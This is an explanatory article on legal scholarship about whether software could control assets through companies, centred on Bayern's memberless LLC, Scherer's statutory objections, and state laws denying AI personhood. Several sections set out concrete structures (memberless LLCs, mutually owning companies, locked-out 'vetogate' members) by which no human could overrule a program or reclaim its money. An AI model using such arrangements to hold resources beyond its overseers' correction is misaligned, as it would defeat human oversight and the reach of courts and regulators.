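# Companies and other legal entities through which an AI could hold assets across jurisdictions

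## Why software cannot own property, and what a company adds

An artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot own a house, hold a bank balance or sign a lease in its own name. A company can, and its owners do not have to run it themselves. Since the mid-2010s, legal scholars have asked what happens if software runs the company for them, and whether the owners could then leave altogether, so that a program alone controls a company that holds property and makes contracts. The question extends beyond company law because a company is of limited use without a bank account, and both banks and governments have rules for finding out who owns or controls a company.

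### Legal persons

A legal person is anything to which the law can ascribe a right, a duty or a power (Bayern 2016, *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*). Human beings qualify by being human, and lawyers call them natural persons. Everything else qualifies because a legislature or a court has decided that it should. Companies are the main example, but temples in India and a river in New Zealand are also legal persons (Chesterman 2026, *From Slaves to Synths?*). Natural persons and other legal persons do not have the same rights. Two companies can merge, for example, but cannot marry.

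Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that the law recognises human beings, who already exist, but constitutes companies, which exist only because of a legal act. A court can therefore dissolve a company, or disregard it to reach the people involved. They also read the river case more narrowly than Chesterman does. On their account, the legal person is an organisation of humans with duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains a thing. By the same reasoning, setting up a company around an AI would create a legal person without making the AI one.

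Alexander and colleagues found that AI systems are legally objects wherever a court or legislature has ruled on the matter, and Utah has written this into statute. An object cannot hold rights or have obligations. When it does damage, courts look for a person to hold responsible, such as a dog's owner, a car's manufacturer or a program's user. Lawsuits that name goods as the defendant, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), only let a court decide who is entitled to the goods when the owner is absent or unknown. Little changed when Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, which Chesterman considers a publicity stunt.

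Contract law follows the same pattern. Software has made trades for years, and American statutes such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make the deals binding without treating the software as a party. The *Restatement of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law on acting for others, describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction unexpectedly. Chesterman compares the program to a pen, since a writer is bound by what the pen writes even if it slips.

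Courts have kept to this view when litigants challenged it, as two cases in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) illustrate. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court held a firm to the consequences of trades made by an algorithm it had deployed, whether or not any human had authorised or foreseen them. A dissenting judge objected that attributing the programmer's intentions to the algorithm is a fiction, and the fiction becomes harder to maintain as software departs further from what its operator had in mind. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. Both disputes were about who bears a loss, but gains are attributed in the same way, so money that a program earns belongs to whoever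 uses the program.

A state could change this by statute. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, though none has to, and that all should refrain for now. His main reason is that an "electronic person" with no property would let its makers shift the blame onto something that cannot pay. But he writes that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if the need arises, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules that already bind other companies.

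Software can already have a kind of possession without a company. Bayern observed in 2014 that Bitcoin lets a program control considerable wealth in its own right, and gave as examples a computer virus and the software that manages a network of vending machines. But a program that holds the keys to a Bitcoin wallet has no claim to the coins that a court would enforce. It cannot sue if someone takes them, or sign a lease if they are to be spent on premises, whereas a company could do both.

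### The parts of an LLC

Most of the scholarship concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a US business form whose owners write most of the rules themselves in a private contract. Suppose Ana wants to put vending machines in office buildings through a company called Corner Vending LLC. Someone she authorizes signs a certificate of formation and files it with Delaware's Secretary of State. Under Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the certificate must give the company's name and the name and address of its registered agent, but it need not name Ana. From the moment of filing, Corner Vending LLC is a separate legal entity, and it owns the machines, the leases and the revenue.

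Ana is the member of Corner Vending, "member" being the statutory word for an owner. Under the Delaware Code the debts are the company's alone, so if it cannot pay its suppliers, they cannot pursue her for the money merely because she is the member. Ana does not want to run the business, so she makes Ben its manager. Otherwise, under the Code's default rule, the members would manage the company, and those with a majority of the interests in the profits would decide. Ben can sign contracts for the company. Unless he and Ana have agreed otherwise, he can also delegate his powers to other people, and the delegation is irrevocable if it is worded that way.

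The registered agent is the person or firm in Delaware that receives court papers and official letters and passes them on to the company. The agent has no say in the business, but the company must have one. If the agent resigns and the company doesn't appoint another within thirty days, the Delaware Code provides for canceling the company's certificate. Corner Vending must also give its agent the name of a natural person who can receive messages, and it must keep a current list of its members and managers in its own files rather than on a public register.

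An LLC's operating agreement is the private contract that determines who owns the company, who makes decisions and who gets the profits. It may be written, oral or implied. Delaware's stated policy is to give "the maximum effect" to freedom of contract, and the range of permissible terms is very wide. An agreement can remove all of a member's voting rights, make amendments depend on an outsider's consent, or admit a sole member who has contributed nothing and has no share of the profits. Such terms have ordinary commercial uses, for instance to assure a lender that the owners will not change the rules during a loan, but they also mean that the legal owner of an LLC may have very little power over it.

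An operating agreement can also let a program decide what a company does. Only a "person" can be a member or manager, and Delaware's long statutory list of persons, which includes humans, trusts and governments, does not mention programs. Ana therefore cannot straightforwardly name a program as manager, but she can add a clause to the operating agreement that obliges Ben to buy and place machines as a particular program directs. Bayern's central idea is that agreements and algorithms have the same structure, so an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm outputs.

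A corporation is harder to place under software control than an LLC. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions put a corporation's affairs under a board of directors and require each director to be a natural person. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for many other states, also requires a corporation to provide for shares that together carry unlimited voting rights, so it cannot eliminate shareholder voting. A program might draft every resolution the board passes, but at least one human would have to serve as a director. An LLC needs no board, which largely explains why scholars looking for a legal entity for software chose it.

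Either form can operate outside the state that created it. American courts generally apply the law of the state that formed a company to questions about its membership and management, a rule known as the internal affairs doctrine. Corner Vending can own machines in Ohio while Delaware law governs who controls it, although it would ordinarily have to register in Ohio to do business there. Bayern concluded that autonomous businesses would be possible across the country if even a single state permitted them.

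### Shell companies, nominees and beneficial owners

Since the certificate need not name Ana, a stranger who looks up Corner Vending may find little more than a registered agent's address. This is lawful and common. Such an entry may belong to a shell company, or to a company that uses a nominee. A shell company is one with no significant business or staff that someone uses to hold assets or pass payments. Corner Vending would become one if it sold its machines and kept only the bank account. A nominee is a person or firm that appears as director or shareholder but acts on another's instructions. Ben would be one if Ana made him the member on paper but kept giving the orders. Delaware's list of persons expressly includes nominees.

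The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of whose name is on its papers. In every version of the story so far, that person is Ana. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has a separate test for identifying the beneficial owner. But AI already poses a problem for the ordinary definition, which depends on there being a human to identify.

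### What it would take for an AI to hold assets

An AI holds assets in a weak sense if it has permission to spend from an account. For it to hold them in the strong sense through a company, the law would have to recognise the company as the owner, the software would have to be in control, and no human could have the power to take the assets back.

Getting a company name under which to hold assets is the easy part, since it takes only a filing and a fee. But the company needs a registered agent and a human contact for as long as it exists, and a court can disregard its separate legal status and look to the people involved.

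A program can control a business to varying degrees. It might reorder stock while Ben checks its choices, or it might run the whole business through his passwords. In both cases Ben can overrule it at any time without breaking a promise to anyone. But if the operating agreement requires him to follow the program, ignoring it is a breach of contract. This gives the program's decisions some legal force, but only if somebody has an interest in enforcing the contract.

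Ordinary companies fall short on the last point, and their owners want them to. As sole member, Ana can rewrite the operating agreement at any time, unless it provides otherwise. She can then dismiss Ben, drop the program and pay herself the takings. An AI that ran Corner Vending for ten years and multiplied its capital would still be operating a human's company. The money would belong to the company in law and to Ana in substance. Clauses that remove her vote would weaken her control, but the company would still have a member whom creditors could find and a court could summon.

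The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki calls a company with no human behind it an algorithmic entity. The best-known proposal for making one is the memberless LLC, which would continue to exist after its last member left. Nobody could then claim the profits or vote to replace the program running the company. Whoever operated the servers could still switch the program off, but the money would stay in the company's name, with nobody obviously entitled to it.

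Blycha and colleagues argue that treating companies as persons has been tolerable because a company acts through people, and a court can make those people pay, bar them from office or send them to prison. On their account, penalties deter a company because someone inside it has reason to fear them. An AI has no liberty to lose and, in the ordinary sense, no assets or reputation either. A company with no people in it would keep its rights, but courts would lose their usual means of making it obey the law.

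### Four positions

Scholars and officials have taken four positions on companies of this kind. A person can hold more than one, because the positions concern different questions: what the law permits, what would follow, and what legislators should do.

Bayern holds that AI-run companies are already possible, because LLC law lets an agreement hand a company's decisions to an algorithm. A 2023 article in *Science* made a related claim about several states' law, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Critics reply that this arrangement is legally unsound, since Delaware, for one, defines an LLC as having one or more members, and they doubt that courts would let a private contract remove the humans. LoPucki considers the prospect dangerous, and argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such company law would let algorithms operate beyond the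 effective reach of regulation. Others think governments would do better to recognise and regulate AI-run companies. In Fortune (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of the firm Norm Ai proposed the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage on behalf of a single member. The draft bill for it, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would accept only applicants able to terminate the agent.

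## The argument that a company without members can act for an AI

The idea of a memberless LLC grew out of an observation about Bitcoin. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University and former software developer, pointed out that trading programs already moved large sums, but always through accounts in the name of a person or firm. Bitcoin requires neither a bank nor a name, so a program could take payments and pay its own bills. Bayern called such a program "independently wealthy software".

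Bayern's example was a program that stores backup copies of people's data. Customers pay it in bitcoins, which it spends on computing power and disk space. He thought building one would be a "relatively minor engineering challenge", and he expected some people to do it for the technical interest and others to contribute because a service with no owner need not make a profit. Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined an ownerless business in a 1986 book, in the form of a corporation that buys back all its own shares. Unlike that corporation, a program with a Bitcoin wallet is not a legal person, so Bayern asked how a responsible creator could fit such a program into American company law. He worked out his answer over the next seven years, at greatest length in the book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021).

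### The four steps

Suppose Ana, the owner of Corner Vending, writes a program that sells online backup storage. It rents server space from large providers, resells it to customers for somewhat more, and moves their files when another provider becomes cheaper. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) uses a very similar service as an example. Ana wants the program to keep running the business after she leaves it, and *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) gives four steps she could take to attempt this.

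First, Ana forms a company, Attic Storage LLC, with herself as the only member and no manager. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model statute on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, "the management and conduct of the company are vested in the members" of such an LLC, so Ana runs it for now. Bayern chose this type of LLC for simplicity and thinks one with a manager would work too.

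Second, she has Attic adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as the program determines. The agreement might provide that the price list on the program's website is Attic's offer to customers, and that an order for server space is Attic's order if it carries the program's digital signature.

Third, she transfers to Attic any equipment the program runs on and her intellectual property in the code. If she kept the copyright, she might later be able to stop the company from using its own software.

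Fourth, Ana withdraws as a member and nobody takes her place. The program could run the business without this step, but as sole member she could end that by rewriting the operating agreement.

Withdrawing would not by itself end Ana's claim to the profits. Under RULLCA's default rule, an LLC must make distributions "in equal shares among members and dissociated members". A dissociated member is one who has left, so Ana would have the first claim to any distribution Attic made. Bayern notes that an operating agreement can easily override this rule, and Ana's would have to if she wanted the company to keep the money permanently.

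After the fourth step, no person has authority inside Attic. The company still has to obey the law, and a state can bring proceedings to dissolve it.

### The statutory basis

The argument depends on whether Attic survives Ana's withdrawal. Ordinary LLCs sometimes lose their last member. Bayern gives the example of a couple who hold the family's assets through an LLC. When one of them dies, the other becomes the sole member, and when the second dies, certain children have thirty days to elect to become members. The company may have no members during those thirty days. RULLCA allows for such gaps. Under section 701(a)(3), a company dissolves after "90 consecutive days" without a member.

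Ninety days without members would be of little use to Attic, but Bayern reads the limit as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Section 110(c) of RULLCA lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list includes some grounds for dissolution, such as a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, but it omits the ninety-day limit. On this reading, Ana could provide in the operating agreement that Attic will continue without members indefinitely. This part of the argument draws a large conclusion from an omission that Bayern conceded in 2014 might be "an oversight".

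New York's statute gives Bayern firmer support. Under section 701 of the state's LLC law, an LLC dissolves when it has no members, with some exceptions. One exception, quoted in Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), lets a company go without members for "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as its operating agreement provides. The legislature expressly let the agreement set the length of the gap, but it is debatable whether a "period" can last forever. Virginia's statute, which Bayern also cites, provides for an LLC that "has no members as of the commencement of its existence" and sets no default deadline for replacing a last member who leaves. Bayern's leading critic, Matthew Scherer, doubts that courts would accept a permanently memberless company under any of these statutes, and most of *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* is Bayern's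 reply to him.

### How an agreement gives effect to a program

Attic has no members or managers, so it needs another way to make decisions. Bayern's solution is an enforceable agreement. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* claims that such an agreement can "give legal effect to the arbitrary discernible states of an algorithm". A discernible state is anything about a program that people can observe and prove to a court, such as a figure in its database or a message it has sent. Bayern and colleagues call this claim the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle".

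*Autonomous Organizations* starts with ordinary contracts, which are full of conditions. A seller might agree to deliver 500,000 items provided that its own supply is adequate. A programmer would recognise this as an if-statement, an instruction that a computer carries out only if a test is met. The parties may legally make a condition as complicated as they like, so long as someone can verify whether it holds. Courts refuse to enforce contracts that are too vague, but Bayern knows of no conventional doctrine against a contract just because it is laborious to work out.

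People also let machines determine what is owed. An electricity company bills its customers for whatever the meter shows, and no employee needs to review the reading. A firm may pay its owners using a formula that runs entirely in software, and they can enforce the payment even if none of them follows the formula in detail. An operating agreement can contain similar conditions. Bayern sees no reason why a company should not likewise be bound to rent the server space that a program orders.

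The word "arbitrary" in Bayern's claim means that it does not matter how the program reached its current state. The legal force comes from the agreement, and a court enforcing it need not ask whether the program understood anything. An escrow program that releases a payment when a parcel arrives would qualify, as would a far more capable AI. In *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021), Bayern writes that even a dog could control a company if the operating agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger. He considers this an advantage because lawmakers could decide which programs may have legal effect without first settling how to measure intelligence or whether a machine can be conscious.

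The storage program's orders could still be hard to verify. If two copies of the program issued conflicting orders, or a thief forged an order, a court could apply Attic's operating agreement only if it could tell which copy counted and which orders were genuine. Before leaving, Ana would have to set out in the agreement how to decide both points, because nobody with authority to amend it would remain.

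A program with no intelligence may also do badly in a lawsuit. If a defendant does not respond to a claim, the claimant can win without a trial, through a default judgment. Bayern accepts that the software would need a way to hire a lawyer, and suggests that a fixed rule would be enough. Alternatively, Ana could retain a lawyer before she leaves, with power only to defend the company against claims.

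### What Attic could own, sign and sue for

Suppose Attic has 5,000 customers who each pay $10 a month, and the server space for each customer's files costs $7. Attic then has $15,000 left over each month. If Bayern is right, that money belongs to the company, and the program determines what happens to it.

Attic could own its code, its computers and any bitcoins it had earned. It could also buy the building that houses its computers, or shares in another company. Bayern thinks nothing in company law would prevent it from having a bank account either, though a bank would have to agree to open one.

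Attic could sign contracts with its customers and with the providers that rent it space. It could also hire a technician or a lawyer, enter a partnership, or act as an agent for another business. The program would settle the terms, and Attic would be the party bound by them.

Attic could sue a customer who did not pay, a provider that lost its files, or a person who took its bitcoins. Attic's customers could sue Attic, and a court could order it to pay them out of its own assets.

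Ana could still face claims for her own wrongs after leaving, because the shield that protects members from the company's debts does not cover them. Bayern therefore thinks that someone who negligently designs a dangerous program could be liable for the harm it does, with or without an LLC. He recognizes that this gives a selfish developer little reason to form one, and suggests that future statutes might relax the designer's liability as an incentive. He also thinks courts should be willing to hear a claim against a program that has no company, if they could enforce the judgment by seizing its cryptographic keys.

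### Companies that own each other, and members without power

Some states may require an LLC to have a member. Bayern offers two fallbacks for that case, both of which he considers less controversial than the memberless company.

The first is for two companies to own each other. Ana would form Attic East LLC and Attic West LLC, each with an operating agreement that defers to the program. She would then make each company a member of the other and withdraw from both. Each company would still have one member, as the statute requires, but no human would own either. This would not work as well with corporations. Delaware, for example, does not let a corporation's shares vote if they belong to a second corporation that the first one controls, because directors could otherwise use those shares to keep themselves in office. Bayern finds no equivalent rule in the typical LLC statute. East and West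 would also never need to vote as members, because their operating agreements would already direct everything they do.

His other fallback keeps human members but leaves them unable to change anything. He borrows the term "vetogates" from political science, where it means the points at which opponents can block a bill. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, picked largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision or amendment, and 20 are paid extra to always vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so the members could never overrule the program.

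A real founder would not need to leave the company without members. Four people who all wanted the program to stay in control could remain as members, require unanimous consent for any interference with it, and promise one another by contract not to interfere. RULLCA also lets an operating agreement require an outsider's approval or "the satisfaction of a condition" before it can be amended, so Ana could limit her own power to change the agreement even as the sole member.

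Locking the members out also carries a risk, because a member can ask a court to dissolve a paralysed LLC. Under RULLCA, the court can do so if it is "not reasonably practicable" to carry on the company's activities in line with its operating agreement. Courts seldom grant such requests, and a New York appellate court has held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot operate effectively under its agreement. Attic could argue strongly against dissolution, since its program would go on selling storage even if the members were deadlocked.

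These fallbacks make the dispute over New York's "period" less decisive. Even if a court ruled that every LLC must have a member, Ana could still have a company that no human can redirect. But the fallbacks are imperfect substitutes for a memberless company, because a court could order the locked-out members to appear before it, and the four friends could agree to release one another from their promises and divide the money. Bayern treats autonomy as a matter of degree and says that drafters can bring a company with members ever closer to the memberless one without quite reaching it.

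### What Bayern does not claim

Bayern agrees that software is not a legal person. In *Autonomous Organizations*, he argues that software can get the practical benefits of personhood by "inhabiting" a company, which is already a legal person. Those benefits belong to private law, which covers contracts, property and claims for injury. He takes no position on whether such a company would have constitutional rights such as freedom of speech.

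At its core, the argument is about what existing statutes permit, not whether they should permit it. In 2014 Bayern thought it too early for firm opinions on the second question, and in 2017 Bayern and colleagues took no view on whether such companies are socially desirable. Bayern is more favourable in his book, where he expects them to be "useful and adaptive and unlikely to be intractable or dangerous", though he accepts that their widespread use would strain the legal system. In the preface, he rejects the label of techno-utopian and says he is inclined to doubt that human-like AI is close. The legal argument does not depend on that forecast, because it is meant to cover both simple and sophisticated programs.

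### The benefits he sees

The main benefit is that a founder can make a promise that they cannot later break. Suppose a book publisher wants an impartial program to license its authors' work. Authors may doubt the program's independence if the publisher can alter it whenever it dislikes a decision, so they have less to fear if the program runs a company that the publisher does not control. Bayern gives several other examples, including a charity that awards grants by fixed criteria long after its donor has died, and an industry body that certifies the reliability of online services and has no staff who could be bribed.

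Customers might also gain. Bayern suggests that vending machines without an owner could charge less because nobody would take a profit, and he compares such a business to a non-profit organisation that needs very little supervision. Attic could likewise cut its price from $10 towards $7 if Ana had written the program to do so.

The public would also have someone to sue. A program running on its own on the internet may have no address and no identifiable owner, whereas an LLC must have a registered agent. Bayern proposed in 2014 that states offer to recognise autonomous companies indefinitely. In return, each company would pay an annual fee, accept court papers electronically, and have to satisfy any judgment against it to keep operating. He thought this was close to how states already treat LLCs.

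These benefits depend on the founder's instructions remaining suitable after the founder has gone. Attic's instructions could become unsuitable if the providers it rents from closed, or if a new privacy law forbade the way it moves files between countries, and no member would be there to amend the agreement. Bayern acknowledges that agreements become less suited to their circumstances over time. He thinks the law of closely held companies, in which courts already protect the owners' reasonable expectations, offers a starting point for dealing with this. He also suggests that governments may want public records that more directly track the humans acting as companies' nominees, because companies can hide who owns them.

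## The argument that statutes and courts would not allow it

The main objection is to the last step, Ana's withdrawal from Attic Storage LLC. Few lawyers would object to her forming the company or moving her code and computers into it. Matthew Scherer raised the objection in three blog posts in 2017 and then in a law review article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Most of what follows comes from that article and from Bayern's 2019 reply, which quotes it at length.

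The two sides disagree about what the statutes mean, and some people who fear AI-run companies reject Scherer's reading. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki credits Bayern with showing that anyone can make an algorithm a legal person this way, although he considers the result dangerous.

### What happens when the last member leaves

Dissolution begins the process of closing an LLC's business, and the LLC remains a legal person until somebody has settled its affairs. The question is whether losing the last member triggers that process, and whether an operating agreement can prevent it.

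Under the Delaware Code, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", with two exceptions. One applies if the last member's personal representative, such as the executor of a dead owner's estate, agrees within ninety days to continue the company and either joins it or has a nominee join. The other applies if the operating agreement provides for admitting a new member after the last one has gone, and someone joins that way within ninety days. In both cases, the new membership counts from the moment the old one ended.

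A Delaware agreement can replace the ninety days with another period, but nothing in the statute lets it waive the requirement for a new member. The legislature put "unless otherwise provided" before a neighbouring rule, which lets members with more than two-thirds of the profits vote to dissolve the company, but not before the rule on having no members. Delaware law is therefore poorly suited to a memberless Attic, unless a court would accept an extremely long deadline, such as a thousand years.

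New York's statute looked more favorable to Bayern's argument, but his quotation about 180 days "or such other period" omits the condition that follows. The New York State Senate's *Section 701. Dissolution* (2014) requires the last member's legal representative to agree in writing, within that period, to continue the company and to admit a new member. The statute sets no maximum for this deadline to replace the member, so Ana could choose a very distant date, but Attic would then depend on a court's willingness to wait for something she never meant to happen. It is also unclear who would be the legal representative of a founder who has resigned and is in good health.

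The New York exception begins with "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement". The most natural reading is that an agreement can remove this exception, so that the company dissolves even if a representative wants to continue it. Bayern's argument works only if the words mean that an agreement can keep the company going without a new member.

The uniform act's text best supports his argument, because it lets a company exist without members for up to ninety days. Utah's version, *Events causing dissolution* (Utah Code, 2024; renumbered October 1, 2026), lets people who hold the rights to most of the company's distributions end that period by consenting to a new member, who then joins.

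Scherer argued that an operating agreement cannot decide when an LLC must dissolve, because the uniform act does not authorize it to. But the act lists only what an agreement may not change, and the ninety-day rule is not on the list. Bayern also cites an official comment from the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), the revised version of RULLCA. The comment describes everything in the dissolution section as default rules except dissolution by a court or by the state. Comments are not law, and states can alter the act when they adopt it, but this comment makes it unlikely that the drafters left the rule off their list by mistake.

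| Law | When the last member leaves | What saves the company | What an operating agreement can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | It dissolves at once, unless an exception applies | A new member joins within 90 days, backdated | The deadline and the way of choosing the new member |
| New York | It dissolves at once, unless the exception applies | The last member's legal representative agrees within 180 days to continue with a new member, backdated | The deadline, and whether the rescue is available |
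| Uniform act | It dissolves after 90 consecutive days | Holders of most distribution rights consent to a new member, who joins | The whole rule, according to the official comment |

### The argument from definitions

Scherer's main argument is that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless", however long it goes without members, because New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". He also points out that the statutes put members or managers in charge, which assumes that a company has some.

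Bayern replies that definitions explain how a statute uses a word and should not decide cases that another section covers. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the dissolution section deals specifically with companies that have lost their members. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, which would include an LLC with no members. Since 1953, the commission that writes the uniform acts has told its drafters to keep substantive rules out of definitions.

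Partnership lawyers have had the same argument. A uniform act defines a partnership as an association of "two or more persons", and Robert Hillman inferred that a partnership must dissolve when only one partner is left. Donald Weidner, who had been the act's reporter, answered that Hillman's reading relied on the definition "to do too much", because the act had separate articles on how partnerships break up.

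Bayern's best evidence is the shelf LLC, which a lawyer forms in advance and keeps until a client needs one. The 2006 text of RULLCA provides for a company that "will have no members" when the state files its certificate. One of the act's two reporters has written that this provision followed considerable debate. A memberless LLC is therefore not a contradiction in terms, and Scherer's claim is too broad.

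But the shelf LLC does not prove that a company can stay memberless after its owner leaves. Under Minnesota's statute, which Bayern cites in his favour, the ninety days start only once a first member has joined. Its drafters evidently distinguished companies that have never had a member from those that have lost all their members.

Scherer also noted that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her". He called this a "legislative Freudian slip" showing that legislators wanted humans in ultimate control. This argument fails because companies have managed other companies for decades, and Bayern found an Illinois statute that uses "his or her" for an applicant that may be a corporation. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, likewise reads American law as requiring human managers only for corporations.

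The definitions matter most in Delaware, where both the definition of an LLC and the rule on dissolution require a member. Bayern's reply relies on an operative section that conflicts with a definition, but these two Delaware provisions agree.

### Whether courts would follow the text

Courts may consider a statute's purpose as well as its wording, and they sometimes reject a literal reading that would produce an absurd result. A sceptic can therefore accept that the uniform act's wording supports Bayern's reading and still expect courts to reject it.

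The provisions on lost members were written for cases where an owner dies. As Rutledge explains in *Adding Insult to Death* (2021), the heirs of an LLC member ordinarily inherit the right to payments but no say in running the company. The remaining members decide whether to admit them. If the dead member was the only one, nobody is left to decide, so legislatures gave executors and heirs a way to become members. An article on Technical.ly that favours AI-run LLCs concedes that the legislators "probably weren't thinking of AI". Ana would be using the provisions to prevent anyone from ever taking over the company, although they were meant to help new owners do so.

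According to the text published by KEYTLaw, California has a separate exception for the death of a sole member, whose membership may pass to the heirs. Its ninety-day limit on a company having no members must therefore cover other departures too, such as a resignation. This helps Bayern show that the law allows such a gap after events other than a death, but it does not make the gap permanent.

Bayern writes that he would gladly give up a literal interpretation that led to bad results, but that a court would need a substantive reason to abandon one. Company law has often expanded beyond its drafters' intentions. In 1953, the legal scholar Bernard Cataldo thought it "most doubtful" that corporate law had ever been meant to cover a company with one owner, but such companies are now common.

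Judges also take freedom of contract in LLC law seriously. The New York ruling on deadlock, *1545 Ocean Avenue*, was based on the operating agreement, whereas courts had often relied on general ideas of fairness in disputes over partnerships and small corporations, according to New York Business Divorce's *It Only Took 16 Years* (2010). However, the court was respecting a bargain between members, so its decision gives less support to an agreement that has outlived everyone who made it.

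To test the charge of absurdity, Bayern imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. Bayern sees no principle of justice or efficiency that, if a court declared the company dissolved, would call for the seller to get the house back and keep the money, or for the state to auction the house.

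The example helps Bayern's argument because the company covered its own expenses and harmed no one. A judge would be less sympathetic to a memberless company that had cheated its customers. Bayern answers that courts should punish the abuse rather than deny that the company exists, just as nobody calls LLC statutes absurd because people use LLCs to hide who owns expensive apartments. But he expressly leaves aside whether memberless companies would make fraud too hard to police, given that fraud requires human intent. If they did, a court would have the substantive reason he asks for.

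### Who could bring the question to court

A court can dissolve an LLC that can no longer carry on business under its agreement, but only if an eligible person asks. According to Justia's *Judicial dissolution* (2015), the request must come from or on behalf of a member or manager in Delaware, and from or on behalf of a member in New York. Attic has no members or managers, and a neighbour or competitor could not use these provisions against it.

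Ana's heirs might also try to take over the winding-up of the company. If Attic saved all of its $15,000 a month, it would have $1.8 million after ten years, enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Delaware lets a member's personal representative or assignee ask the court for control of a dissolved company's winding-up, and Public.Law's *N.Y. Limited Liability Company Law Section 703* contains a similar rule. The heirs would have to persuade a judge that these rules still apply to someone who resigned long before she died.

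However, no one has to request dissolution for lack of members. In Delaware it happens automatically unless one of the two exceptions applies. A customer whom Attic sued for an unpaid bill could argue that Attic had dissolved, and so could a buyer's lawyer checking whether Attic had the power to sell its building.

Bayern replies that a dissolved company still has legal powers. Scherer quotes a 1934 New York decision describing dissolution as a corporation's "utter extinction", but the state's highest court reversed that decision the following year. Today a dissolved LLC can sue and be sued while its affairs are being settled. This may take years, and people who are not members may do it. Bayern concludes that an algorithm could control the LLC even during this period.

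He is right that Attic would not vanish, but it would have lost its purpose. Under the Delaware Code, whoever winds up a company may settle its business, sell its property, pay its creditors and distribute the remainder to its members. Those powers do not include selling storage to new customers indefinitely. Attic would also have no members to receive the remainder.

Courts can also disregard a company's separate status and hold the people behind it responsible, usually because those people treated the company as an extension of themselves or used it to commit fraud. Ana would risk this if she claimed to have left but kept giving orders and taking the profits. If she had actually left, a court would have no controller to hold responsible, and creditors could collect only from Attic's own assets.

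The law can block this structure only if someone discovers it. Operating agreements are private, and Bayern argues that founders willing to lie about theirs would be hard to catch, so "we probably could not prevent this structure" even if courts rejected it. This enforcement problem does not help a founder who wants a company that will stand up in court.

No American court is known to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software. Both sides argue from the wording of statutes and from cases about ordinary businesses. A judgment in one state would not settle how another state's statute works.

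### No members, or members without power

In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. The two differ very little from day to day, because in both the program decides and no human can overrule it.

A company with powerless members satisfies even the Delaware statute, so it never dissolves for lack of a member, but any of those members could ask a court to dissolve it. Suppose Attic had the 1,000 randomly chosen members Bayern imagines, with equal shares in whatever remained after its debts. If a judge dissolved the company while it held $1.8 million, each member would receive about $1,800. The court would probably refuse as long as the program was still selling storage. The agreement could also deny members a share, which would remove their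 incentive to apply.

Two companies that own each other, like Attic East and Attic West, are harder to challenge, because each would have the member that Delaware's statute requires but neither would have a human member who could ask for dissolution. According to Bayern, Scherer himself seems to accept that workarounds like these are feasible, and wrote that he saw nothing that "would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

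Scherer's textual argument probably rules out a memberless company in Delaware, but Ana could respond by forming a second LLC. Each company would then have a member, as the definition requires, so sceptics would have to rely on the statute's purpose or the absurdity of the result. Bayern doubts that courts could draw a workable line between autonomous companies and nearly autonomous ones. A legislature could draw one more easily, for example by requiring every LLC to have a human manager, as Delaware already requires human directors for corporations.

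### State laws against AI personhood

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) counts bills on AI personhood in twelve states since 2022. By September 1, 2026, four had become law: Idaho's in 2022, North Dakota's in 2023, Utah's in 2024, and Tennessee's. All four deny legal personhood to AI systems. Idaho's law also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and its sponsor introduced it before ChatGPT existed.

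Newer bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would declare AI systems "non-sentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. Alexander and Caviola do not list any of the three as enacted.

The debate over these measures has mostly been about what makes human beings special, which has little to do with who runs an LLC. The Ohio measure's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has invoked the religious doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, discusses the Idaho and Utah laws in connection with a view that ties legal personhood to genetics.

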